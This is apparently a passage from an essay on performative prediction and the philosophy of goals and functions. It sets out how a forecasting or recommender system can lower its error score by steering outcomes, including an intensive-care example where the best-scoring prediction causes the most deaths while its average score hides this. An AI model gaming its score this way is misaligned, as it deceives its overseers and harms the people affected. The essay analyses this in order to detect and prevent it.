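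In Perdomo's example of what can go wrong, the true chance of the event jumps when the forecast passes 0.5. If the forecast is 0.5 or lower, the true chance is one percentage point above it, and if the forecast is higher than 0.5, the true chance is one point below it. A forecaster that tosses a coin between 0.5 and a slightly larger number will be right on average, and its small mistakes will be almost impossible to detect. Its expected squared error is about 0.25. If it had published 0 or 1, the error would have been 0.01. Someone comparing these forecasts with the results might conclude that the forecaster was good at its job and had no influence.

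Perdomo concludes that a good predictor needs to steer as well as forecast accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a danger, since a predictor that publishes something other than the true chance to score better is dishonest. They prefer methods that end at an accurate forecast, even when several forecasts would be accurate, because which one the method reaches then depends on accidents such as the starting point and serves no goal. They and Perdomo disagree partly about what a small error is good for. Perdomo deliberately sets aside the choice of what to measure and asks only about predictive accuracy, but it is hard to recommend steering without asking what outcomes it leads to.

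*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an example from intensive care. A hospital uses a program to predict each patient's chance of dying, and gives extra care to those above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the program predicts 90%, they get the care and only 20% die. After being refit to that result, the program predicts 20%, so the next patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. With repeated refitting, the predictions swing back and forth across the threshold indefinitely.

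The selected forecaster would stop the swinging by settling on a prediction of exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care. Without that care, 90% of the patients die, so the expected squared error is 0.13. Any prediction above 70% would save most of them but would have an expected error of at least 0.41. The best-scoring prediction therefore causes the highest death rate, and a doctor reading the program's excellent average score would have no reason to suspect this.

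Asking for separate predictions with and without the extra care doesn't help by itself. Suppose patients have a 90% chance of dying without the care and an 80% chance of surviving with it. A single predictor can give the correct 90% figure for death without care, but falsely predict an even higher chance of death with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody tests the false prediction. The expected error is 0.09, because death without care is more predictable than survival with it. Accurate predictions would lead to treatment and an expected error of 0.16.

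Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each one by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Pushing the hospital towards the more predictable choice then raises every predictor's accuracy by the same amount, so no predictor's score improves. But a predictor can improve its score by correcting a rival's false report. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for combining the reports, this scoring leads the hospital to its preferred treatment if every predictor knows the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption, but the proposal shows that a scoring system can reward accuracy without also rewarding influence. Finding out how often ordinary training teaches a predictor to exploit its influence would take experiments.

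### Measuring how far a platform can move people

A predictor can lower its error by steering only if it can influence people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this ability called performative power. For each change a firm could make, such as a new way of ranking search results, the measure averages how much each participant's data would have differed had the firm made that change. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

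If the fair forecaster currently publishes 0.5 and may switch to any other number, its power over the chance of a sell-out is 0.3, because it could raise the chance to 0.8 or cut it to 0.2. If a town rule limits changes to ten percentage points, its power is only 0.06. Power also depends on the alternatives people have. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave either one. A firm with no performative power can reduce its error only by learning, not by steering, just as a small seller has to accept the market price.

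Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a search engine's power to influence what people click. Their browser extension ran in the background while people searched, rearranging results to imitate changes to the search engine's algorithm. It assigned the arrangements at random, so the researchers could attribute differences in clicks to the order of the results. Consistently moving the top result down the page could change its traffic by as much as 66%.

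That figure covers only what people click once they are on the search page. To estimate the effect on a whole website, the researchers imagined a shopping site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google and is among the top two results for 70% of those. They assumed that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place, and applied the smaller figure to both places to be cautious. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 30%, the share of the site's traffic that Google could influence. The result depends on invented shares, although the first is realistic. In its case against Google over comparison shopping, the European Commission reported that up to 82% of incoming traffic to such services in Europe came through Google search in 2012.

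The experiment is good evidence that the order of search results changes what people click on, but it can't show that Google uses this effect in any particular direction. The extension had a large effect on clicks by rearranging results at random, yet it would be odd to say it steered anyone towards anything.

### What a comparison leaves out

The split between learning and steering, like performative power, relies on comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. On a comparative account, a system steers whenever it brings an outcome closer to some particular result. This account is attractive because it doesn't require a mind, experiments can test it, and every other account needs a comparison too, since a system that makes no difference can't steer anybody.

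Almost any influence brings an outcome closer to something, whether that is a full fair or a half-empty one. If any result can count as the target, all influence is steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split avoids this by fixing the target in advance as a smaller error, which is quite different from a full fair. Two towns could run the same selected forecaster and end up with forecasts of 1 in one town and 0 in the other. The first town might think the program was promoting its fair, and the second might suspect sabotage, when in both places the program had only made attendance more predictable.

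The choice of alternative matters just as much. When the program switches from 0.5 to 1, the steering term is −0.30. If it publishes 1 again the following year, the term is zero because the forecast hasn't changed, although the forecast is still keeping the chance of a sell-out at 0.8. Compared with a forecast of 0, the term would be −0.60. A comparative account can use one of these baselines throughout, but the choice needs a reason.

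The account also counts lucky shifts as steering. Suppose the program calculates 0.5 and the typesetter prints 1 by mistake. The expected error on the old world is 0.50, and moving the world reduces it by 0.30. The figures are the same for a selected forecaster that reached 1 through hundreds of trials. Requiring the effect to be regular wouldn't exclude the misprint, because a faulty printing plate could produce a 1 every year for a decade, and the effect would be regular but still accidental.

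These cases differ in why the number is there, which performative power leaves out by design. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reasonably count this as an advantage, since an investigator can measure what a platform does to its users without first understanding a complicated market. But complaints about platforms often allege more than an effect. In a case that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite, the United States Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of "deliberately" steering shoppers away from certain offers. An experiment on clicks could establish how many shoppers moved without providing any evidence that Amazon steered them deliberately.

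Three fairs each have a published forecast of 1, for different reasons. At the first, the printing plate is faulty. At the second, a selected forecaster has settled on 1 but still tests other numbers from time to time. At the third, an organiser overrides the program every year because he wants a crowd. The three forecasts have the same effect on readers, the same expected error and the same performative power. Suppose the newspaper then moves all three to an inside page, so that a forecast of 1 gives only a 0.5 chance of a sell-out. The faulty plate still prints 1. The selected forecaster gradually lowers its forecast to 0.125, which makes its fair even emptier. The organiser keeps the forecast at 1 and pays for a poster to help draw a crowd.

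## Can a mechanism have a goal without a mind?

The faulty plate, the selected forecaster and the organiser all published a 1 until the newspaper moved the forecast, and then only the organiser tried to win back the crowd. The feedback account of purpose uses differences like this to decide whether a thing has a goal. It counts a thing as having a goal if it corrects itself when it strays from a certain state, which a torpedo can do without a mind.

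The account comes from a wartime project. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Because a shell takes time to reach an aircraft, the gun has to aim at where the aircraft will be, and their device was meant to extrapolate that position from tracking data. It never worked well, but it got Wiener thinking about machines that act to close the gap between the present state and a target. He and Bigelow wrote up the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

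### From the roulette wheel to the cat

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define behaviour as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. They deliberately ignore what the thing is made of. They then divide behaviour into two kinds and divide one of those again.

They start with energy. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. (Taken strictly, this rules out the fair forecaster at once, because the readers supply the energy that fills the fair. But it also rules out a thermostat, which only switches a furnace on and off, unless we count the furnace as part of the system.)

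Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with something else. Otherwise they call it random. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose, and a clock has a purpose for its owner but does not move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because the goal is part of how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses to drink, and the muscle movements follow without being chosen individually.

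Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal alter it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees during the strike could change the movement in time, whereas a homing torpedo keeps adjusting its course. The torpedo is guided by negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour and the correction reduces the error. Positive feedback instead adds to what is already happening, as in some amplifiers. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback. They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need such feedback, which seems to exclude the snake's strike. They probably mean that every purposeful act needs a signal from the goal at some time, and that the snake gets its signal before it strikes.

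Feedback can also make things worse. A machine that overshoots a moving light gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their lips. The hospital program whose predictions kept swinging between 90% and 20% had a similar fault, though its swings did not grow.

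Their last division concerns prediction, a refinement of purpose that many purposeful things lack. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go, and a bloodhound follows a trail in the same way. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a bow and arrow requires a still higher order of prediction.

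### Richard Taylor and the car

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to almost every definition in Rosenblueth and colleagues' paper. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. They never define "correlation", although their definition of a goal depends on it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a lifeless machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes.

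The motionless object is a minor problem, since it supplies no energy and the first division excludes it. The objection about goals is more damaging. Suppose a car runs out of petrol beside a church. It has moved under its own power and reached a final condition in which it has a definite spatial relation to the church. The definition of purposeful behaviour allows an observer to call the church the car's goal. The narrower requirement of negative feedback does exclude the church, because the car's distance from it never affected the car's course.

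Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with the example of a different car, which follows a man along a road, apparently in order to run him down. The driver may be a person or a mechanism with sensors and controls. They saw no important difference between the two for studying the car's behaviour. They argued that "purpose" is useful in science only if we can recognise it from what a thing does, without speculating about what it is made of.

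They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of his own, and he gave one in a rejoinder. He held that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires an outcome and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. He used "belief" broadly. Taylor wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

Rosenblueth and Wiener have the stronger argument about the man on the road. He wants to know whether the car will turn when he turns, and he can find out by jumping aside, whether a person or a mechanism is driving. The mechanical car has no desires, but it would be odd to deny on those grounds that it is pursuing him.

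But Taylor is right that the feedback account describes what the car is doing and leaves out what the human driver wants or intends. She may be trying to hit the man, to frighten him, or to return the wallet he dropped, and for half a mile she might drive the same way in each case. She knows which she is trying to do without watching the car, as Taylor pointed out about agents in general. Taylor's own account has a difficulty too, because once a belief can be something that never crossed the believer's mind, he needs a further reason to say that the mechanical car has no beliefs.

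The dispute also exposed a tension in the original paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to judge things from outside, but whether a thing uses feedback depends on which signals affect it. Someone watching a snake catch a motionless frog can't tell whether the snake corrected its strike. Finding out from outside takes an experiment, such as moving the frog mid-strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves relied on the speed of nerve impulses, which is a fact about the snake's insides. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that the critics had mostly attacked the paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological". Both sides had largely accepted the notion of feedback without examining it.

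### Marbles, thermostats and missing matches

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, working from the 1940s to the 1970s, defined goal-directedness as a pattern in how a thing behaves across many different conditions. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) credits Sommerhoff and Nagel with identifying the pattern's two main features, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to a path towards the goal after being knocked off it. Plasticity is finding such a path from many different starting points. A torpedo shows persistence when it recovers from a strong current, and plasticity when it finds the ship from wherever the submarine releases it.

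A marble in a bowl has both features, since it rolls back to the bottom when flicked and gets there from any point on the side. Yet most people would not say that the marble is trying to reach the bottom. Nagel therefore added the condition that the laws of nature must allow the disturbance and the correction to vary independently. When they do go together, it is because the system links them.

A thermostat meets this condition. When a window blows open and the room cools, the thermostat turns on the furnace. If someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the furnace, the room still cools but the furnace stays off. The marble has no such wire, because pushing it up the side of the bowl by itself produces a force back towards the bottom, and nobody can remove that force while leaving the marble, the bowl and gravity as they were. Someone could flatten the bowl, but whether that removes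 a link or replaces the system is partly a matter of judgement. Still, the condition identifies a real difference, because only the thermostat has a part whose job is to respond to the error.

A search for something that isn't there is harder to account for. A man gropes around a dark room for matches, but there are none. He is plainly looking for them. He resumes the search if the telephone interrupts him, and he would search whichever door he came in by. But he can't be receiving signals from the matches, and he never reaches the final condition of holding them.

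The account can survive this case if a goal is a state rather than an object. If a thermostat is set to 30 degrees in a house whose furnace can reach only 25, the room never reaches 30, so no signal can come from a room in that state. The furnace still runs constantly because the thermostat compares the actual temperature with its setting. Likewise, the man would stop searching if his fingers closed on a matchbox. The account then needs something inside the system that determines what would count as success. In the thermostat we can point to the dial, but for the man we would have to say what makes his search a search for matches rather than a lighter, which takes us back to Taylor's desires and beliefs.

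### Does the direction come from outside?

The biologist Daniel McShea instead looks for the source of direction outside the goal-directed thing. In his "field theory", the thing moves inside a larger structure, called a field, that guides it wherever it goes. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, point out that a torpedo's electronics contain no information about where the ship is. The torpedo gets that information from the ship's sound, and if a current pushes it off course, it can recover only while it is within range of that sound. In this theory, persistence and plasticity are signs of a goal, and the field explains how a thing can show them.

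Experiments support the claim about guidance by fields in particular cases. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west, but they stop in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in straight lines, which keeps them clear of thieves. When researchers fitted the beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way. Fields can also be social, as with the laws and expectations that govern paying for a pack of gum. The town's newspaper could be part of such a field for people deciding whether to go to the fair.

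*Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter on the theory, says explicitly that goal-directedness requires no intentionality, so a mechanism can have a goal without a mind. But the theory is very permissive. Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally. They also treat the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field that drives caribou towards places with fewer mosquitoes. They reply to the charge of permissiveness that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive and nobody objects to it.

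A field can also guide two things toward opposite goals. The sound of a ship's engines draws the torpedo in and could drive a frightened fish away. Both can use the sound to locate the ship, but whether each approaches or flees depends on the torpedo or the fish itself. Field theory is therefore persuasive about where guidance comes from, but much less so about what makes one state the goal.

Some biologists object to this way of talking. In *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, is an agent capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity. They call the idea theoretically unsound and see no evidence that it can advance experiments. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used of human behaviour, and that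 extending it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life. Their criticism covers more than field theory. They prefer the explanation that natural selection has produced complex feedback mechanisms, so they reject the word "agency" but accept the kind of mechanism that the 1943 paper called purposeful.

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that a goal explains nothing unless we can connect it to some detectable feature of the system other than what the system ends up doing. If the only evidence that a car was heading for a church is that it stopped there, the goal merely redescribes the stop. This argument applies to any account of goals, and the science writer Philip Ball quotes it in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* and calls it a good point. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that biologists can find such a detectable feature without appealing to natural selection. A thermostat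 does have one, its dial, which an engineer can read before the furnace has ever run.

Ball thinks they go wrong in treating goal-directedness and adaptation as rival explanations. Evolution explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular hare will dodge left or right, or whether a particular fox will give up. To predict that, a biologist has to know how the chase works. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a stricter test for living things, which is whether something can still keep itself going when moved elsewhere in its normal environment. A bacterium and a honey-bee colony usually can. A gene can't, so it isn't a candidate for having goals. A torpedo would also fail, but Bourrat and Barron restrict the test to biology, and it would be strange to require self-maintenance of a machine whose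 only task destroys it.

### Steering without prediction, and prediction without steering

James Watt's governor, which he fitted to steam engines in the late 1780s, steers an engine's speed without predicting anything. The engine spins a pair of heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When a new load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. The governor has persistence and plasticity. It also meets the test of independence, because removing a pin from the linkage would stop the balls from moving the valve even though they kept swinging.

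Taylor noted that the governor and the thermostat had appeared in this debate long before cybernetics, in the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's 1917 paper *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. Perry discussed a thesis very like the one of 1943, but his own definition of purpose was stricter. He proposed that an action has a purpose if it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. The governor would not qualify, because it has no expectations. That seems a good reason to deny that it has a mind, but not to deny that it steers the engine.

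Prediction isn't enough to give a mechanism a goal either. A barometer can forecast a storm, but it has no influence on the weather, and if the storm failed to arrive, nothing in the barometer would work to bring it about.

### What prediction adds to control

Prediction helps most when a correction takes time to work. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and a shell needs ten seconds to reach it, a gunner who aims at the aircraft will miss by a kilometre. Aiming again at its new position will produce another miss of the same size, so the gunner has to aim ahead. Prediction also lets a system act before any error has occurred, as when a householder lights the stove because she has heard that frost is coming. A governor can't do this, because it responds only after the speed has changed.

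Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to prove something much stronger in a 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They defined a regulator as anything whose actions, together with the state of the system, determine an outcome. A good regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as it becomes less predictable.

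A greenhouse illustrates the core of the proof. On cloudy days the gardener sometimes shuts the vents, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes opens them, which gives 15. Suppose 20 degrees is at least as common as 15 over the year. If she always shut the vents on cloudy days, some of the 15s would become 20s, so the temperatures would be more uniform and their entropy would fall. (If 15 were more common, she should always open them.) So the best regulator never lets the same state lead to two different outcomes. Where two actions would give the same outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. The state then determines the action. Conant and Ashby called such a mapping from states to actions a model of the system.

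That is a very thin sense of "model".

- The mapping may be constant. If shut vents gave 20 degrees in all weathers, the simplest perfect regulator would be a vent that had rusted shut.
- It need not involve the future. A list of what to do in each present state is enough, and nothing in the list has to stand for what will happen next.
- The theorem rewards uniform outcomes, good or bad. A greenhouse that kills every plant at a steady 50 degrees is perfectly regulated.
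- It concerns the best possible regulator. A governor does useful work while letting the engine run slightly slower under a heavy load.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that whatever steers must predict, still less that it must know what it is doing. Nor does it turn a predictor into a regulator, since an accurate forecast controls nothing until something acts on it. (Active inference, a theory in neuroscience, joins the two by treating action as a way of making one's own predictions come true.)

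### What do the forecasters restore?

A simple program could steer the fair by raising its forecast whenever sell-outs became rarer than some target and lowering it whenever they became more common. With a target of 44%, it would defeat the fire officer by doubling its forecast when the newspaper moved the forecast to an inside page. With a target of 70%, it would fall short, like the thermostat with the weak furnace. Its forecast on the inside page would climb to 1 and stay there, but only half the fairs would sell out. On the feedback account, this program has a goal, although it has no knowledge of people and its forecasts are very inaccurate.

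The refitted forecaster looks similar at first. After a misprint, its forecast and the chance of a sell-out both drift back to 0.5, as they do from any starting point. An observer who knew about persistence and plasticity might conclude that the program was aiming for a fair that sells out half the time.

Disturbing the readers instead of the forecast shows that this is wrong. Suppose the forecast moves to an inside page while the program is publishing 0.5. The chance of a sell-out drops to 0.35, so the program publishes 0.35, and the chance drops again, to 0.305. The forecast and the chance both settle at about 0.286. The program has restored the match between its forecast and the frequency of sell-outs without doing anything to bring back the old crowd, because each new forecast is the old one plus the last error.

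The refitted forecaster even magnifies changes in attendance. Suppose the forecast is back on the front page, and a new road adds 0.1 to the chance of a sell-out whatever the forecast. The chance rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The program then publishes 0.6, which raises the chance to 0.66. The process ends at 0.75, so a disturbance of 0.1 has produced a change of 0.25. The loop reduces the forecast's error through negative feedback while amplifying changes in attendance through positive feedback. On the feedback account, the refitted forecaster therefore steers its forecast towards accuracy but only influences the fair.

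The selected forecaster restores a low error score. It doesn't fit the 1943 definition exactly, because it compares the scores of the forecasts it has tried with each other instead of with a set level, but it does have persistence and plasticity. If a misprint replaces its forecast of 1 with 0.5 for a while, its score gets worse, and the program goes back to 1. Unlike the refitted forecaster, it reaches its low error partly by changing the fair, using the crowd much as the torpedo uses its rudder.

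The program will switch to a forecast that draws a different crowd once that forecast scores better. Suppose it has published 1 for years, and 80% of the fairs have sold out. Then a rival event lowers the chance of a sell-out by 0.1, whatever the forecast. A forecast of 1 now gives a 0.7 chance of a sell-out and an expected error of 0.30, while a forecast of 0 would give a 0.1 chance and an expected error of 0.10. The next time the program tries 0 for long enough to compare the scores, it will keep that forecast, and nine fairs out of ten will fail to sell out. The organisers had thought for years that the program was on their side, but its change of forecast would account for 60 percentage points of the 70-point fall in the sell-out rate, with the rival event causing the other 10.

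## Is a prediction made because of what it brings about?

The organisers had assumed that the purpose of the selected forecaster's forecasts was to fill the fair. Under the selection account, the test of such an assumption is whether a thing is there because of what things of its kind have brought about. For a forecast, the test is whether the program publishes that number rather than another partly because of the number's effect on readers.

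### Hearts, stripes and lucky flies

In Larry Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with insisting on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit, and describes a lucky benefit that is very regular. Because of their chemistry, many invertebrates develop faster in heat and end up smaller. Fruit flies need to be larger where the air is dry, so that they don't dry out. One Middle Eastern population lives where the hot areas are humid and the cool ones dry, so heat makes the flies small only where the air is humid enough for small flies. Around Puerto Rico the hot areas are dry,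 and the same chemistry makes flies small where they need to be large. The Middle Eastern flies benefit in every generation, but they would have this chemistry whether or not it helped them, so adjusting their size is not its function.

Natural selection shows how something can be there because of what it does without an effect producing its own cause. Biologists often say that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, and Garson, a philosopher of biology, points out that they mean this as a causal explanation of why zebras have stripes. Suppose the zebra's ancestors differed in how striped they were. Flies bit the more striped animals less, those animals left more foals, and the foals inherited the stripes. After many generations the whole herd is striped. Today's stripes are there because of what earlier stripes did, so each cause comes before its effect. The process needs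 no foresight. If the flies died out tomorrow, foals would still be born striped, because selection can only retain what has already worked.

Wright wrote his formula in the present tense, but *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines function by a thing's history. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did something and it exists partly because they did it. A thing can also get a function from whatever produced it, as a new kind of can opener does from its inventor.

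Millikan's main argument for looking at history is that things can fail at their purpose. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping. If purposes depended on what a thing does now, or tends to do, it would be hard to say what the heart is failing at. She makes the same complaint about a second formula of Wright's, on which an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring about the goal and occurs because of that tendency. It is unclear how strong the tendency has to be, and perhaps most mating displays attract no mate. On Millikan's account they are still for attracting mates, as long as earlier displays attracted enough mates to explain why animals still display.

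### What put the number there

The philosopher Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to learning. According to Godfrey-Smith, Dretske held that learning can make a state inside an animal cause a movement because that state indicates something about the world. The idea depends on separating what triggers a behaviour from what gave the system its structure. If a rat presses a lever whenever a light comes on, the light triggers the press, but it doesn't explain why the rat's brain links the light to pressing rather than grooming. The explanation is that pressing the lever in the light brought food on earlier occasions.

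A clerk might start the refitted forecaster and the selected forecaster with the same keystroke, but their numbers have different histories. The refitted forecaster publishes 0.5 because half the fairs sold out after its last forecast. The selected forecaster publishes 1 because earlier forecasts of 1 made sell-outs more likely and so scored better than the forecasts it had tried before them. If readers had ignored the forecast, a 1 would have scored badly and the program would have dropped it. The effect of a forecast of 1 on readers is therefore part of the reason the program publishes 1.

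The selected forecaster also meets Millikan's copying condition. Each year's 1 reproduces a stored setting, which the program kept because of what earlier 1s had done. The program published the first 1 as a trial, not because of any effect on readers.

History also explains the sense in which a forecast can fail. After the newspaper moves the forecast to an inside page, a 1 no longer fills the fair, but the program keeps publishing it until new trials find a better number. Like the diseased heart, the 1 is there because of an effect it no longer has.

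The refitted forecaster's 0.5 still has a purpose. Its engineers built the program to match the observed frequency, so on Millikan's account each number it publishes has the function of matching that frequency. But the rule doesn't depend on how the number affects readers, so affecting them is not the number's function, even though the effect is real and regular, like the heat's effect on the lucky flies.

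### Reversing the readers' response

Records of how a system came to behave as it does are often missing, in which case an experiment may help. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

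Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice. It can choose to go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way three times out of four, it would do better choosing left. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches is an agent by their definition. They describe the mouse as becoming "aware" of the change, but learning from repeated trials is enough to count.

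Suppose high forecasts put people off the fair instead of attracting them, so that the chance of a sell-out becomes 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 1 now leads to a 0.2 chance of a sell-out and an expected error of 0.80. A forecast of 0.5 leads to a 0.5 chance and an expected error of 0.25, the lowest possible, so the selected forecaster moves from 1 to 0.5. The refitted forecaster was already publishing 0.5 and stays there, because half the fairs still sell out after that forecast. The test seems to lead to the same conclusion as the histories did.

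It gives the opposite answer if we change the fair differently. Suppose the new road opens and the chance of a sell-out becomes 0.3 + 0.6p.

| Chance of a sell-out | Refitted forecaster settles at | Selected forecaster, starting from 1, settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6p, the original rule | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 − 0.6p, response reversed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 + 0.6p, new road | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 whatever the forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |

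With the new road, the refitted forecaster's predictions change and the selected forecaster's do not. The refitted forecaster's predictions change because sell-outs have become more frequent, and they would change even if they had played no part in that increase. A change in predictions is therefore not enough to show which forecaster is aiming at something.

Kenton and colleagues include a safeguard like this in their formal definition. An output counts as a decision only if its response to some change in the world disappears once the output's own effects are cut off. Suppose the newspaper stops printing the forecast, so nobody sees it. If a road raises the share of fairs that sell out from 50% to 60%, the refitted forecaster still moves from 0.5 to 0.6. Its response doesn't depend on the forecast having any effect, so the forecast is not a decision.

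The selected forecaster would also follow the road if nobody read its forecasts, because the forecast would still affect its score. The safeguard requires removing that effect too. If the program got the same score whatever number it published, the road would make no difference to which number it kept, so its forecast passes as a decision.

A simpler way to tell the two programs apart is to change what other forecasts would lead to while keeping the result of the current forecast the same. Suppose the chance of a sell-out becomes 0.8 whatever the selected forecaster publishes. Its forecast of 1 has the same results as before, but when it tries 0.8 it finds an expected error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1, and it switches. Such a change could never affect what the refitted forecaster publishes, because that program uses only the results that followed its last forecast.

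Even this version depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone turns a heater into a cooler, its existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. So although the thermostat has a goal on the feedback account, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They treat most systems trained by reward the same way, because training in a different world would have produced different behaviour, but the finished system no longer adapts.

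Suppose the town runs the selected forecaster's trials for a few years, then locks the winning forecast of 1 and deletes the rest of the program. If the readers' response reverses, the locked number stays at 1 and fails the test. On the selection account, it still has its purpose because the trials are the reason it is there.

Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a proposal for making recommender systems safer. A system rewarded for clicks may gain by changing users' opinions, so the proposal was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. They point out this may not work if engineers fit the model to past clicks. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the records would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues say such a system can be interpreted as influencing people in a goal-directed way. This interpretation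 needs care, because the refitted forecaster also changes its output when readers' reactions change the records. We would still need to know whether the system chooses recommendations for their effect on people's opinions or only follows a pattern in the data.

### A gas leak, a rock and a busy printer

The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected that Wright's formula assigns functions to accidents. In one of his examples, gas leaks from a hose and knocks out anyone who comes to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is a result of the leak, so by the formula the leak's function is to release gas. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's examples, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The small rock would wash away without the large one on top of it, so it is there because it holds up the large one, but nobody thinks that is its function.

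Millikan's copying condition excludes both the leak and the rock, because neither is a copy of an earlier one. Godfrey-Smith accepts this solution for biology but notes that it makes the theory less general. When an individual animal learns something, the state that learning recruits is hard to describe as a copy of earlier states that did the same job, so Dretske's cases fit Wright's simple formula better than Millikan's.

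Copying may not be enough, either. Suppose the 1 printed by the faulty plate draws such large crowds that the town's only printer spends every autumn on tickets and never has time to replace the plate. Each year's 1 is then a copy made by the same plate, and it is there because earlier 1s drew a crowd, but it is still a misprint. Godfrey-Smith mentions that Millikan also requires the explanation to refer to a process of selection, which rules this case out. The plate never printed anything but a 1, so nothing selected that number over others. The selected forecaster, by contrast, published other numbers and dropped them because of how they turned out.

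The same condition is needed for the refitted forecaster. Last year's forecast of 0.5 helped to produce a sell-out rate of 0.5, which led the program to publish 0.5 again. This forecast, too, is partly a result of its own earlier effects, so Wright's formula by itself might give it the function of keeping the sell-out rate at 0.5. But the program published 0.5 because it copied the observed frequency, and it would have done the same if the weather had produced that frequency. The effects of 0.5 compared with other forecasts played no part. At a fair where nobody reads the forecast and half the years sell out anyway, the program still publishes 0.5. The selected forecaster stops publishing 1 there, because a forecast of 1 scores well only if it changes what readers do.

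### A duplicate with no history

Millikan imagines that molecules come together by chance to form an exact double of you. The thing in its chest looks like a heart and pumps blood, but on her account it has no function because it is not a copy of earlier hearts. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose either. Many philosophers think this shows that her account is wrong.

She replies that the double's heart is like fool's gold. It has the marks we use to recognise purposes but lacks what produces those marks in every real case. Similarly, we can recognise an acid because it turns litmus paper red, but that isn't what makes it an acid. She adds that nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever come about without the right history.

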